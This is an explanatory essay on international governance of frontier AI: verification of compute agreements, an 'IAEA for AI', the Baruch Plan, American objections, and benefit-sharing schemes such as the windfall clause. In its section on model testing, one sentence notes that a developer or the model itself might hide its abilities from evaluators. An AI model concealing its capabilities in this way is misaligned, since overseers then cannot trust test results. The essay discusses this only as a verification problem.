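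However, refusing to sign a treaty would not remove the danger of war, because states that fear a rival's superintelligence may attack its data centres anyway. This is an assumption behind the proposals for deterrence by sabotage. Under a treaty, every government would at least know which activities might provoke an attack, and could show inspectors that it was not engaged in them. But members would also commit to acting against projects they might otherwise have ignored, which gives a government that doubts the danger of superintelligence a good reason not to sign.

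## An international institution and how it could verify an agreement

A treaty limiting AI would need someone to check that its members complied. Most proposals give this work to a new international body, often called "an IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The phrase covers at least five jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, licensing dangerous projects, inspecting, and bringing governments together in an emergency. One organisation need not do all five, and the IAEA itself does not license anything.

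### Five jobs and their models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for assessing the science, and the UN's AI panel already resembles it. A full IPCC assessment takes about six years, and governments approve the summary line by line. AI changes far too fast for that process, though the UN panel reports every year. A bigger difference is that anyone can measure the sea's temperature, while much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to its developer.

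People look to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model for AI standards. It writes safety standards for air travel and audits how well countries apply them, but national authorities license the airlines. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but its standards matter because countries can refuse to let unsafe airlines land, as the European Union does with every airline from certain countries. Countries would find it harder to keep out an AI company, which can serve foreign customers remotely or publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Aviation standards also draw on a century of crash investigations, whereas the science of testing AI models is young.

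There is no good precedent for an international licensing body that decides whether a company in California can train an AI model. The International Seabed Authority grants contracts to explore for minerals, but only on seabed that belongs to no country. No global body decides whether a government may build a nuclear reactor on its own territory.

The IAEA is the model for inspection. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with what a country has declared. This works because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can find in a swab of dust. AI chips leave no such traces, and the same chip can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. Even nuclear inspectors failed in Iraq, where they spent the 1980s checking declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they were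 visiting. After the programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA sought much wider access.

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a model for emergencies. A government must tell the WHO within 24 hours about any outbreak it judges might become an international emergency. The WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it cannot order them. Outsiders can often detect a disease or a nuclear accident that a government has not reported. In 1986 a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Australia had no such warning of the break-in at its Medicare portal and had to wait for OpenAI to report it.

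The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) borrows from all these bodies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. They propose a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly to coordinate, set standards and oversee how countries apply them. The emergency measures they propose go well beyond the WHO's and include suspending hazardous research, halting deployments and freezing financial flows.

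They take the idea of binding arbitration from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO is a discouraging example, because its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A powerful government could do the same to an AI tribunal. The World Internet Conference report accepts that nobody can simply copy existing institutions, and notes that international rules usually take years to negotiate, while AI developers release improvements every month or even every week.

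### Certifying countries and controlling chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more specific plan that leaves licensing to national governments. Each country's regulator would assess the risks of a frontier training run before it began, audit data centres and decide whether a model was safe enough to release. An International AI Agency would develop common safeguards and check that countries applied them. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and trying inspections only later. Like the IAEA, it would also promote peaceful uses of AI.

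Belfield's "NPT for AI" is a Secure Chips Agreement. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system of regulation. This would pressure governments much as the threat of losing landing rights does in aviation. Members would start by recording every advanced chip in a registry under a unique identity number. Random audits would come next, followed eventually by security features in the chips.

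AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, which is that fewer companies make the key inputs. Belfield notes that each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also expects frontier training to become so expensive that an agency would need to watch only five to ten companies. He thinks his proposals would make much less sense if AI stopped improving with more compute, or if developers learned to manage with much less.

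The plan would constrain chip importers better than it would constrain the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States does not need permission to import chips that its own companies design, and China could respond by making more of its own. Belfield's plan would also build on American export controls, which the Chinese government is unlikely to accept as a neutral starting point. The World Internet Conference report criticises such controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation.

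### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed a much stronger institution. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

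The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning nuclear weapons and destroying the existing ones, and it refused to give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb.

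The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Perhaps no plan could have worked, since Stalin was determined to have the bomb.

The same dispute over whether inspections or limits should come first could easily arise over AI. A country that is behind will suspect that a control body exists to keep it there, and a country that is ahead will not want to stop before it can inspect the others. Starting inspections and limits together, in small steps, would reduce the risk to both. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, succeeded partly because it inspects nuclear facilities without owning them, which is less than Baruch had asked for.

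### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. It assumes that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. Scher later led the work on the draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence.

Inspectors would first need to know where the AI chips are. In the simplest method, each country declares its data centres and lists the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample, and install cameras and monitored gates so that nobody can remove chips between visits.

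Inspectors can detect the removal of many chips by checking a small random sample. If a government has secretly moved 500 chips out of a data centre with 10,000, inspectors who look for 100 chips chosen at random have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 50, their chance falls to about 40 per cent, so they also need the cameras.

New chips are easier to track than the millions that companies sold before anyone kept a registry, because fewer than 20 factories make the new ones.

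Chips could also prove their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server if the reply arrives within two milliseconds. But if somebody extracted the key, another machine could reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could prevent a major state from extracting the key, and think secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

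They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about six megawatts of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres in the world have more than ten megawatts of power, and most data centres do little AI work. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but probably not what kind of chips are inside.

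### How long a secret training run would take

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second does about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk, takes about 289,000 chip-days.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power needed |
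|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 290 days | About 1.2 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 29 days | About 12 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 3 days | About 120 megawatts |

The draft treaty assumes chips that do about two and a half times as many operations per second, which would shorten all these times by 60 per cent.

A cheater would therefore have to be either easy to notice or slow. A cheater with 100,000 chips could finish the training between two inspections, but would find it very hard to buy that many chips in secret and to hide a site that used as much power as 110,000 homes. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary building, but they would have to run for more than nine months. In that time, an inspector might notice missing chips, or an engineer might talk.

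Better algorithms reduce this advantage every year. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate at which training a model of the same ability takes two-thirds less compute each year. At that rate, a cheater with 1,000 chips could after two years train an equally capable model in 32 days instead of 290. Those with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too, so they may well keep the most capable models. This would reassure a government whose main fear is falling behind, but not one that thinks any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous.

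In distributed training, a developer spreads one training run over several sites. A government with 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 data centres, none of which would stand out. This might cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, which would hardly deter a state. But the government would still need to acquire 100,000 chips, so a registry tracking chips from the factory could reveal them even if a search for large buildings did not. Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they reduce the total number of chips needed.

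### Checking what a cluster computes

Members of an agreement would want to keep using their chips for permitted work, such as running a chatbot. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish that work from a forbidden training run, even though both consist of the same basic arithmetic.

Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text, but not the huge amounts of data that chips constantly exchange in a large training run. The data centre could still answer users' questions, because that takes only a few dozen or a few hundred chips working together. Inspectors would not have to look at anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if an agreement comes soon. However, it might also block images and video, and it could stop working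 if developers learned to train with much less communication between chips.

Inspectors could also monitor how much power the chips use. This check alone is easy to fool, because a cheater could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20 per cent more slowly. It works better if inspectors read the code once, record the pattern of power use while the chips do approved work, and ask to see the code again only when the pattern changes.

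The operator of a permitted training run could keep a full record of it, including the data, the settings and snapshots of the model taken during training. Inspectors would choose a few short segments, rerun them on other computers, and check whether each one produces the next recorded snapshot. If they all do, the training happened as declared. The check takes only a small part of the original compute.

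The operator can then add up all the work that inspectors have confirmed and show that the chips had too little computing capacity left for a violation. In 90 days, 10,000 chips can do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. To rule out a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to account for about 68 per cent of those operations. To rule out one of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, it has to account for about 97 per cent.

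Verifying how much computation a training run used would be difficult because the number of operations can't be calculated exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. A cheater could claim to have repeated calculations when it had not, and use the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for a secret run five times larger than the draft treaty allows.

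A longer-term idea is to seal each AI chip in a box with a secure processor that monitors or restricts what the chip does. The box would destroy the chip if anybody tampered with it. If this worked, inspectors might not need to know where the chip was.

### Protecting secrets during inspection

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the code and the model's weights, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Ideally they would use a data centre that both sides trusted, whose computers reported only whether the training matched the declaration. But both governments would have to believe that nobody had hidden a weakness in the equipment, and Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder about chips designed by an American company.

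Without trusted equipment, people could do more of the checking. Inspectors could live at the data centre for a while, rarely contacting home, and some of what they learned might be out of date by the time they left. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, a government that lets foreigners read its code does not have to wait for secure chips. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that governments have fewer reasons to refuse a visit.

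If an agreement requires tests of a model, inspectors have to know that the model they test is the one in use. A secure part of a chip can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anybody alters them. Confirming that the models match is close to a solved problem in principle. It is much harder to know whether a test accurately measures the model's abilities, since the developer or the model itself might hide them.

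### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A government that cheats has to trust its staff not to reveal it. An agreement could give whistleblowers a safe way to report violations and a right to asylum, and let inspectors interview researchers on neutral ground. Intelligence agencies would also keep spying. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI or to making advanced chips. If many of them disappeared from their usual jobs, other governments might notice, though tracking them all would invade their privacy.

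These methods need no new technology, and they can reveal violations that a chip count would miss, such as a company ignoring a vaguely worded safety promise. But they depend on AI development needing many people, and if AI does more of the research, there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each method and estimated how long it would take to develop:

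| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that prove their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
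| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The estimates are rough, date from November 2024 and assume strong political support, so they are not a reliable schedule. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements at short notice if they allowed intrusive inspections, but that most of the methods need years of development first.

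They concentrate on large training runs because these are the easiest to monitor. If the danger came from using existing models or training them a little further, inspectors might have to monitor far more computers, perhaps even laptops for small models. They also doubt that their methods would still work if AI became much more capable. The most ambitious hacking operations today might involve the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years, but a government with AI as good as human experts might have the equivalent of 100,000. The Hugging Face attack, which involved roughly 700 agents, has made this worry less hypothetical than it was in 2024.

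### The American case against a global body

The US government rejects a global regulator in principle, however good the inspections might be. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a fuller case at the Security Council. Taken together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

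1. Nobody can govern a technology without understanding it.
2. Each country's own representatives should make its laws on AI.
3. National measures can deal with the dangers.
4. The United States is ahead, and whoever wins in AI wins altogether.
5. So countries should build up their own expertise and share what works, without a global regulator.

The Indian Express reported that Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." That is a good reason to be wary of detailed global rules for systems that do not exist yet. But national governments also struggle to understand the technology, and many cannot afford their own experts, so a shared body could help them. Inspectors can also count chips without understanding everything a model might do.

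The point about representation is stronger. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf and told other governments to do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Voters can remove a legislator, but not the head of an international agency. However, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the US Senate would have to consent before the United States could join. Australians' representatives, meanwhile, have little control over how a company in San Francisco trains its agents, whatever laws they pass.

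Kratsios's examples of national measures were the government's work with frontier developers on testing, clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities, and existing law enforcement powers. These could make American models safer for everyone, but they do nothing about dangerous models built elsewhere. For this reason, Guterres has argued that national measures are not enough. He asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

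The American position has some logic, because a leader gives up more than its rivals under a limit that applies to everyone. Scher and Thiergart concede that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security kept frontier AI inside the United States, where the government could control it through domestic regulation. But Trump has also argued that the country does not need new regulations specific to AI, and this alternative depends on regulation to be safe.

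Trump also dismissed the warnings about AI, saying they came from people who had wrongly predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Even if some of them did predict that, they could still be right about AI, and several of the most prominent warnings come from people who build it.

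The American objection applies much more to some of the five jobs than to others. Kratsios supports dialogue as long as it does not "drift towards global governance" (quoted in News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). Scientific assessment, voluntary standards and the exchange of information about incidents could all meet that condition, but compulsory licensing could not. Inspections would probably need a separate agreement that Washington saw as in its own interest.

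China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. But Beijing gives up little by supporting oversight while Washington is blocking it, and neither statement is an offer to admit foreign inspectors.

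### Whether the institution would have too much power

People who worry about concentration of power have their own reason to fear a strong institution, because a body that could enter every large data centre, approve training runs and halt research in an emergency would itself be very powerful. An international authority could also remotely change what Scher and Thiergart's secure processors allow a chip to do, so whoever controlled the updates might be able to switch off a country's AI. In June 2026 a single American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from users everywhere, and an authority with control over the chips could do the same to every model at once.

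Scher and Thiergart also want AI chips gathered in fewer countries and fewer buildings to make inspection easier. They point out that people elsewhere could still use the chips over the internet. But those users would depend on the countries where the chips were, and a government that wanted to seize the chips would know where to find them.

The simplest safeguard is to give inspection and enforcement to different bodies. IAEA inspectors establish and report facts, but they cannot punish anybody. The agency's board, made up of governments' representatives, decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the Security Council. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, and licensing could stay with national regulators, as Belfield suggests. If an agreement used secure processors, it could require several governments to approve each update, so that no government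 could change the processors' restrictions alone.

The World Internet Conference report emphasises fair procedure. It asks for hearings before decisions, open and traceable rules, independent arbitration, and a real say for countries at every stage of development. It cites a UN count of participation in seven recent AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none. Wider membership would make it harder for a few governments to run the institution for their own benefit, but it would not protect a country the majority disliked. Each country also needs some protection for its secrets and a way to challenge a finding against it.

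Such safeguards can make the institution slower. An emergency halt may come too late if 20 governments have to approve it, but letting one director order it gives that person extraordinary power. The draft treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes seems a sensible compromise. However, the American and Chinese vetoes also protect those two countries from enforcement, which Baruch wanted to avoid.

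Power would not stay dispersed without an international institution. In his last address to the General Assembly, Guterres described "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals, as Mint reported. An inspectorate that could only observe and report would have modest power by comparison. A body that also licensed training runs would be harder to justify, and one that owned the most capable models would need checks at least as strong as those on a national government.

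## Sharing the benefits of AI and sharing control over it

Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but countries also need a reason to sign one. A government that gives up frontier AI, or the chance to develop it later, will want something in return. Benefit-sharing would give it money or services derived from AI, or access to AI, but no control over it. Power-sharing would give it a say in how others develop and use frontier AI, or part-ownership of it.

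### Where one ends and the other begins

| What a country receives | Can the provider take it back? | What control the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only future payments | None, unless it buys chips with the money |
| Cheap access to a model over the internet | Yes, within hours | None |
| Time on computers abroad | Yes | Over its own projects, within the provider's rules |
| Chips delivered to its territory | Not easily | Over whatever it runs on them |
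| Non-voting shares in a developer | Not easily | None |
| Voting shares in a developer | Not easily | A say in proportion to its holding |
| A vote on which models to train | Only by breaking the agreement | Some, or a great deal if it has a veto |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, instead defines power-sharing as any transfer that significantly changes the balance of power between provider and recipient. A $100 million grant for rural clinics is benefit-sharing on either definition. But $100 billion a year with no conditions could pay for a frontier AI programme, so it would probably count as power-sharing under the essay's definition, even though the recipient gets no say in anyone else's AI.

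Donating compute can share control over AI or only its benefits, depending on who holds the chips. A university that borrows time on American computers can lose access overnight, while a government with the chips in its own building can train what it likes until they wear out or become obsolete.

Shares give less control than they seem to. A 1 per cent stake brings a dividend and almost no influence. Shareholders with enough votes can overrule a company's managers, but they can't overrule the government of the country where it is based. Even a large foreign shareholder in Anthropic could not have stopped the US government from ordering the company to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

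### Fairness and self-interest

The argument from fairness is that people everywhere bear the risks of frontier AI while a few countries collect most of the profits. Bengio's claim that AI should be a global public good is one version of this argument. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI, which produces text and images, gets much of its value from training data that people took centuries to create. AI could also deprive poorer countries of the advantage of cheap labour, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

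None of this determines how much anyone is owed. If the complaint is about risk, money is an odd remedy. People who live beside a dangerous chemical plant may accept compensation, but many would rather have a say in how its owners run it. Fairness is therefore at least as strong a reason to share control over AI as to share its benefits.

Markets may spread the benefits without any agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and that prices have been falling. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost a software developer about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Falling prices should lower those percentages, but they do little to help the third of the world's people without reliable internet access.

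A government that doesn't care about fairness may still want to share the benefits of AI, because sharing can make other countries less eager to race. In RAND's model of the race to AGI, suppose accelerating adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of winning, the gap between first and second place is worth 10, and the shared cost of racing is 2. The temptation to accelerate is 30 per cent of 10, or 3, which exceeds the cost, so both countries race. If the winner has to give the loser 2, the gap shrinks by twice that amount, to 6, because the winner loses what the loser gains. The temptation then falls to 1.8, which is less than the cost, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

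This works better with money than with technology. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could bring a trailing country close enough to winning that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Governments also share technology out of self-interest. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision between two foreign satellites could endanger American ones. Sharing AI that finds software vulnerabilities or detects epidemics early might similarly protect the country that shares it. Some people in the Trump administration have supported wider access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets.

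### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known agreement that trades restraint for access to technology. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, members promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Members have kept the promise of restraint better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. But members may have held back for reasons other than access to civil nuclear technology. West Germany and Japan, for example, could have built bombs, but the United States promised to defend them.

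The record on peaceful technology is mixed. About 30 countries generate nuclear electricity, but most bought their reactors or built their own, and many poorer members of the treaty generate none. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to open the reactors it classed as civil to inspection, but it did not give up its weapons.

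The nuclear powers have kept their side least well. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). But New START, the treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and some countries are adding to their stockpiles. Bandarra credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but finds that progress on disarmament has been far more difficult (*No Consensus, Again*, 2026).

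In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The United States insisted that the text criticise Iran, which Iran refused to accept. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international safeguards. The 2015 conference had failed over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation. These disputes were mostly about particular conflicts, and the treaty remains in force. But a government asked to open its data centres to inspectors may notice that inspections did not protect Iran's facilities. The United States would answer that Iran had not met its own obligations.

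The promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline and no penalty, which made it easy to put off. An AI agreement that offered access immediately and a fair share of the profits later would have the same weakness.

### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a country values developing frontier AI alone at 4. If it joins an agreement and gives up its programme, it gets access to other countries' AI, worth 3, and the promise of a transfer worth t. The transfer arrives with probability q. The numbers are illustrative. The country should join only if

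3 + qt > 4,

which means that t must be greater than 1/q. If the transfer is certain to arrive, anything above 1 is enough. If the chance is one half, the promise has to exceed 2, and if it is one tenth, the promise has to exceed 10.

Credibility therefore matters as much as generosity, since halving the chance of payment reduces the value of an offer as much as halving the payment. Distrust also raises the amount an honest provider has to pay. If the other country thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of payment, the provider has to hand over ten times as much as it would if it were fully trusted.

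Bigger promises may be harder to believe, because the provider would save more by breaking them. Suppose the probability of payment is q = 1 − t/3, where t is the amount promised. The expected transfer then peaks at 0.75, when t is 1.5, so no promise of any size would persuade the country to join.

Paying part of the sum in advance greatly reduces how much the provider has to promise for later. If the provider hands over 0.5 when the country signs, the remaining promise has to be worth only 0.5. At a one-in-ten chance of payment, a promise just above 5 is enough, instead of one above 10. But the provider must then worry that the country will take the money and restart its programme, so both sides may prefer instalments.

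Access isn't certain either, as the June 2026 order showed. If access has an 80 per cent chance of lasting and is worth nothing otherwise, its expected value falls from 3 to 2.4. If the transfer has an even chance of being paid, it then has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2.

A provider could also make refusal worse for the country. If export controls cut the value of going it alone from 4 to 2.5, the country would join for access worth 3 and no transfer. Dennis and colleagues describe a coercive version, in which a leading state introduces new trade controls and then offers to ease them in exchange for a deal that protects its lead. The provider may give up less this way than by making a transfer, but a country that joined only because it could not buy chips would have good reason to leave once it could make them.

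Ukraine's experience shows that stronger countries can break their promises to weaker ones. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make American promises more believable. The United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises, put valuable assets in escrow, accept international oversight, and proceed in steps that either side could reverse. For instance, China might halt its most advanced work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

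The essay admits that these methods might stop working. If advanced AI made the leading country so strong that nobody could punish it, it could break almost any promise with few consequences. Expecting this would be enough for other countries to refuse a deal today. In the example, q could fall sharply just when AI made the promised transfer most valuable. This is a strong reason to start paying early.

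### The windfall clause

In the best-known scheme for sharing money, companies would make the promise instead of governments. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The donation would rise with the company's profits as a share of everything the world produces in a year:

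| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. The clause would raise far less from today's companies. With world output at roughly $115 trillion, a company that made $200 billion in a year would owe less than $1 billion.

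The idea depends on companies signing before they expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060, the expected cost of signing would be $649 million in present value. (Discounting their figures from 2060 to 2019 at their own rate of 10 per cent a year gives closer to $1 billion.) They note that the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave over $400 million that year, so the commitment would have been affordable. But if the chance of success were 20 per cent, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, and a shorter wait would increase it further. Companies therefore become harder to persuade as such profits become more likely or closer.

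Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this duty does not necessarily rule out giving away $488 billion, because courts consider what a decision was worth when the directors made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year, and the options were reasonable pay at the time because such a large gain was so unlikely.

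Many people would rather have elected governments tax the profits and decide how to spend the revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and say the clause could require less from a company whose tax bill is already high. But they think the clause is easier to campaign for, because only a company has to be persuaded and not a political majority. They also point out that the money can go abroad, whereas governments spend most tax revenue at home. Companies might still use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and a careful contract could prevent only some of these.

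OpenAI's original structure was similar in spirit. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to the non-profit that controlled the company. Dennis and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a set level.

OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society cope with disruption from AI, as Nolan (2025) reported. If OpenAI is very successful, the foundation may well get more from its shares than it would have got under the cap. But if OpenAI made the vast profits that the windfall clause is meant for, the cap would have sent nearly all the excess to the non-profit, whereas shareholders can now keep most of it. Even OpenAI, which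 promises in its charter that benefits will be broadly distributed, gave up its most ambitious commitment once investors expected to make a great deal of money.

### What governments could share

Dennis and colleagues consider three things that countries could share: money, access to finished AI systems, and the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else. But governments have a poor record of giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. An international fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so that payments would rise as the companies became more valuable. Its members would have to agree on how to divide the money. If every state received the same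 amount, Tuvalu would get as much as India. Payments to governments might enrich officials, while payments to individuals would let foreigners decide how to distribute large sums inside another country.

Access is easier to provide, but it also makes misuse easier. Resources could help a country build its own industry, but it would need several together, because chips are of little use without electricity and engineers.

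Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects such as internet infrastructure and specialised AI for health care and farming. These would help people soon and build some trust. However, they would do little for the strategic bargain, because a government with serious hopes of developing frontier AI is unlikely to give up those hopes in exchange for such projects. Even modest sharing has been slow to develop. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the world still lacked systematic mechanisms for it.

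*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States share the benefits of AI to get other countries to accept its lead. A secure lead might give American developers time for safety work. The government could offer foreigners models one to three generations behind the best, or models that do only one job, and could monitor their use or slow the models down. It could offer Taiwan protection in return for help with the chip supply, and offer rivals defensive tools, such as systems for detecting biological attacks, if they stopped their most dangerous projects.

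According to the essay, benefits alone would probably not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China would worry that the United States might break the agreement and keep the technology, and China might even attack American data centres to prevent this. The United States might therefore have to offer some control over its best models. The essay's main precedent, the Marshall Plan, does not show that a rival would accept benefits without control. The United States helped Western European countries rebuild their industries after the Second World War without asking them to abandon a strategic technology in return.

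Some benefits are also easier to withdraw than others. If the United States provided a model over the internet, it could cut off access if somebody misused the model, so other countries could not rely on having it. If it handed over the model's weights, other countries could rely on having the model, but the United States could never get the weights back.

### Joint development

Countries could instead build frontier AI together. People often call this "a CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European governments pooled their money to build particle accelerators that few could have afforded alone. Every member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the laboratory publishes its research.

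Belfield, whose plans for an international AI agency and a chip agreement were discussed earlier, thinks the comparison fails because frontier AI has military uses and other countries would try to steal it. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He instead proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

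The partners would pay for a very large cluster of chips, probably in the United States and under American security. They would start with a pilot and expand if it went well. Chipmakers would later sell their best chips to the project first, perhaps exclusively, so companies that wanted to work at the frontier would have to join. Allied countries could use the resulting models over the internet or receive copies through licensed organisations.

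Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its allies, because it would not want them to outvote it. Allies could object or withdraw, and he thinks the threat of withdrawal would give them some influence, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Such a project would share much less power than CERN does. It would mainly give allies access, and some leverage if they were hard to replace.

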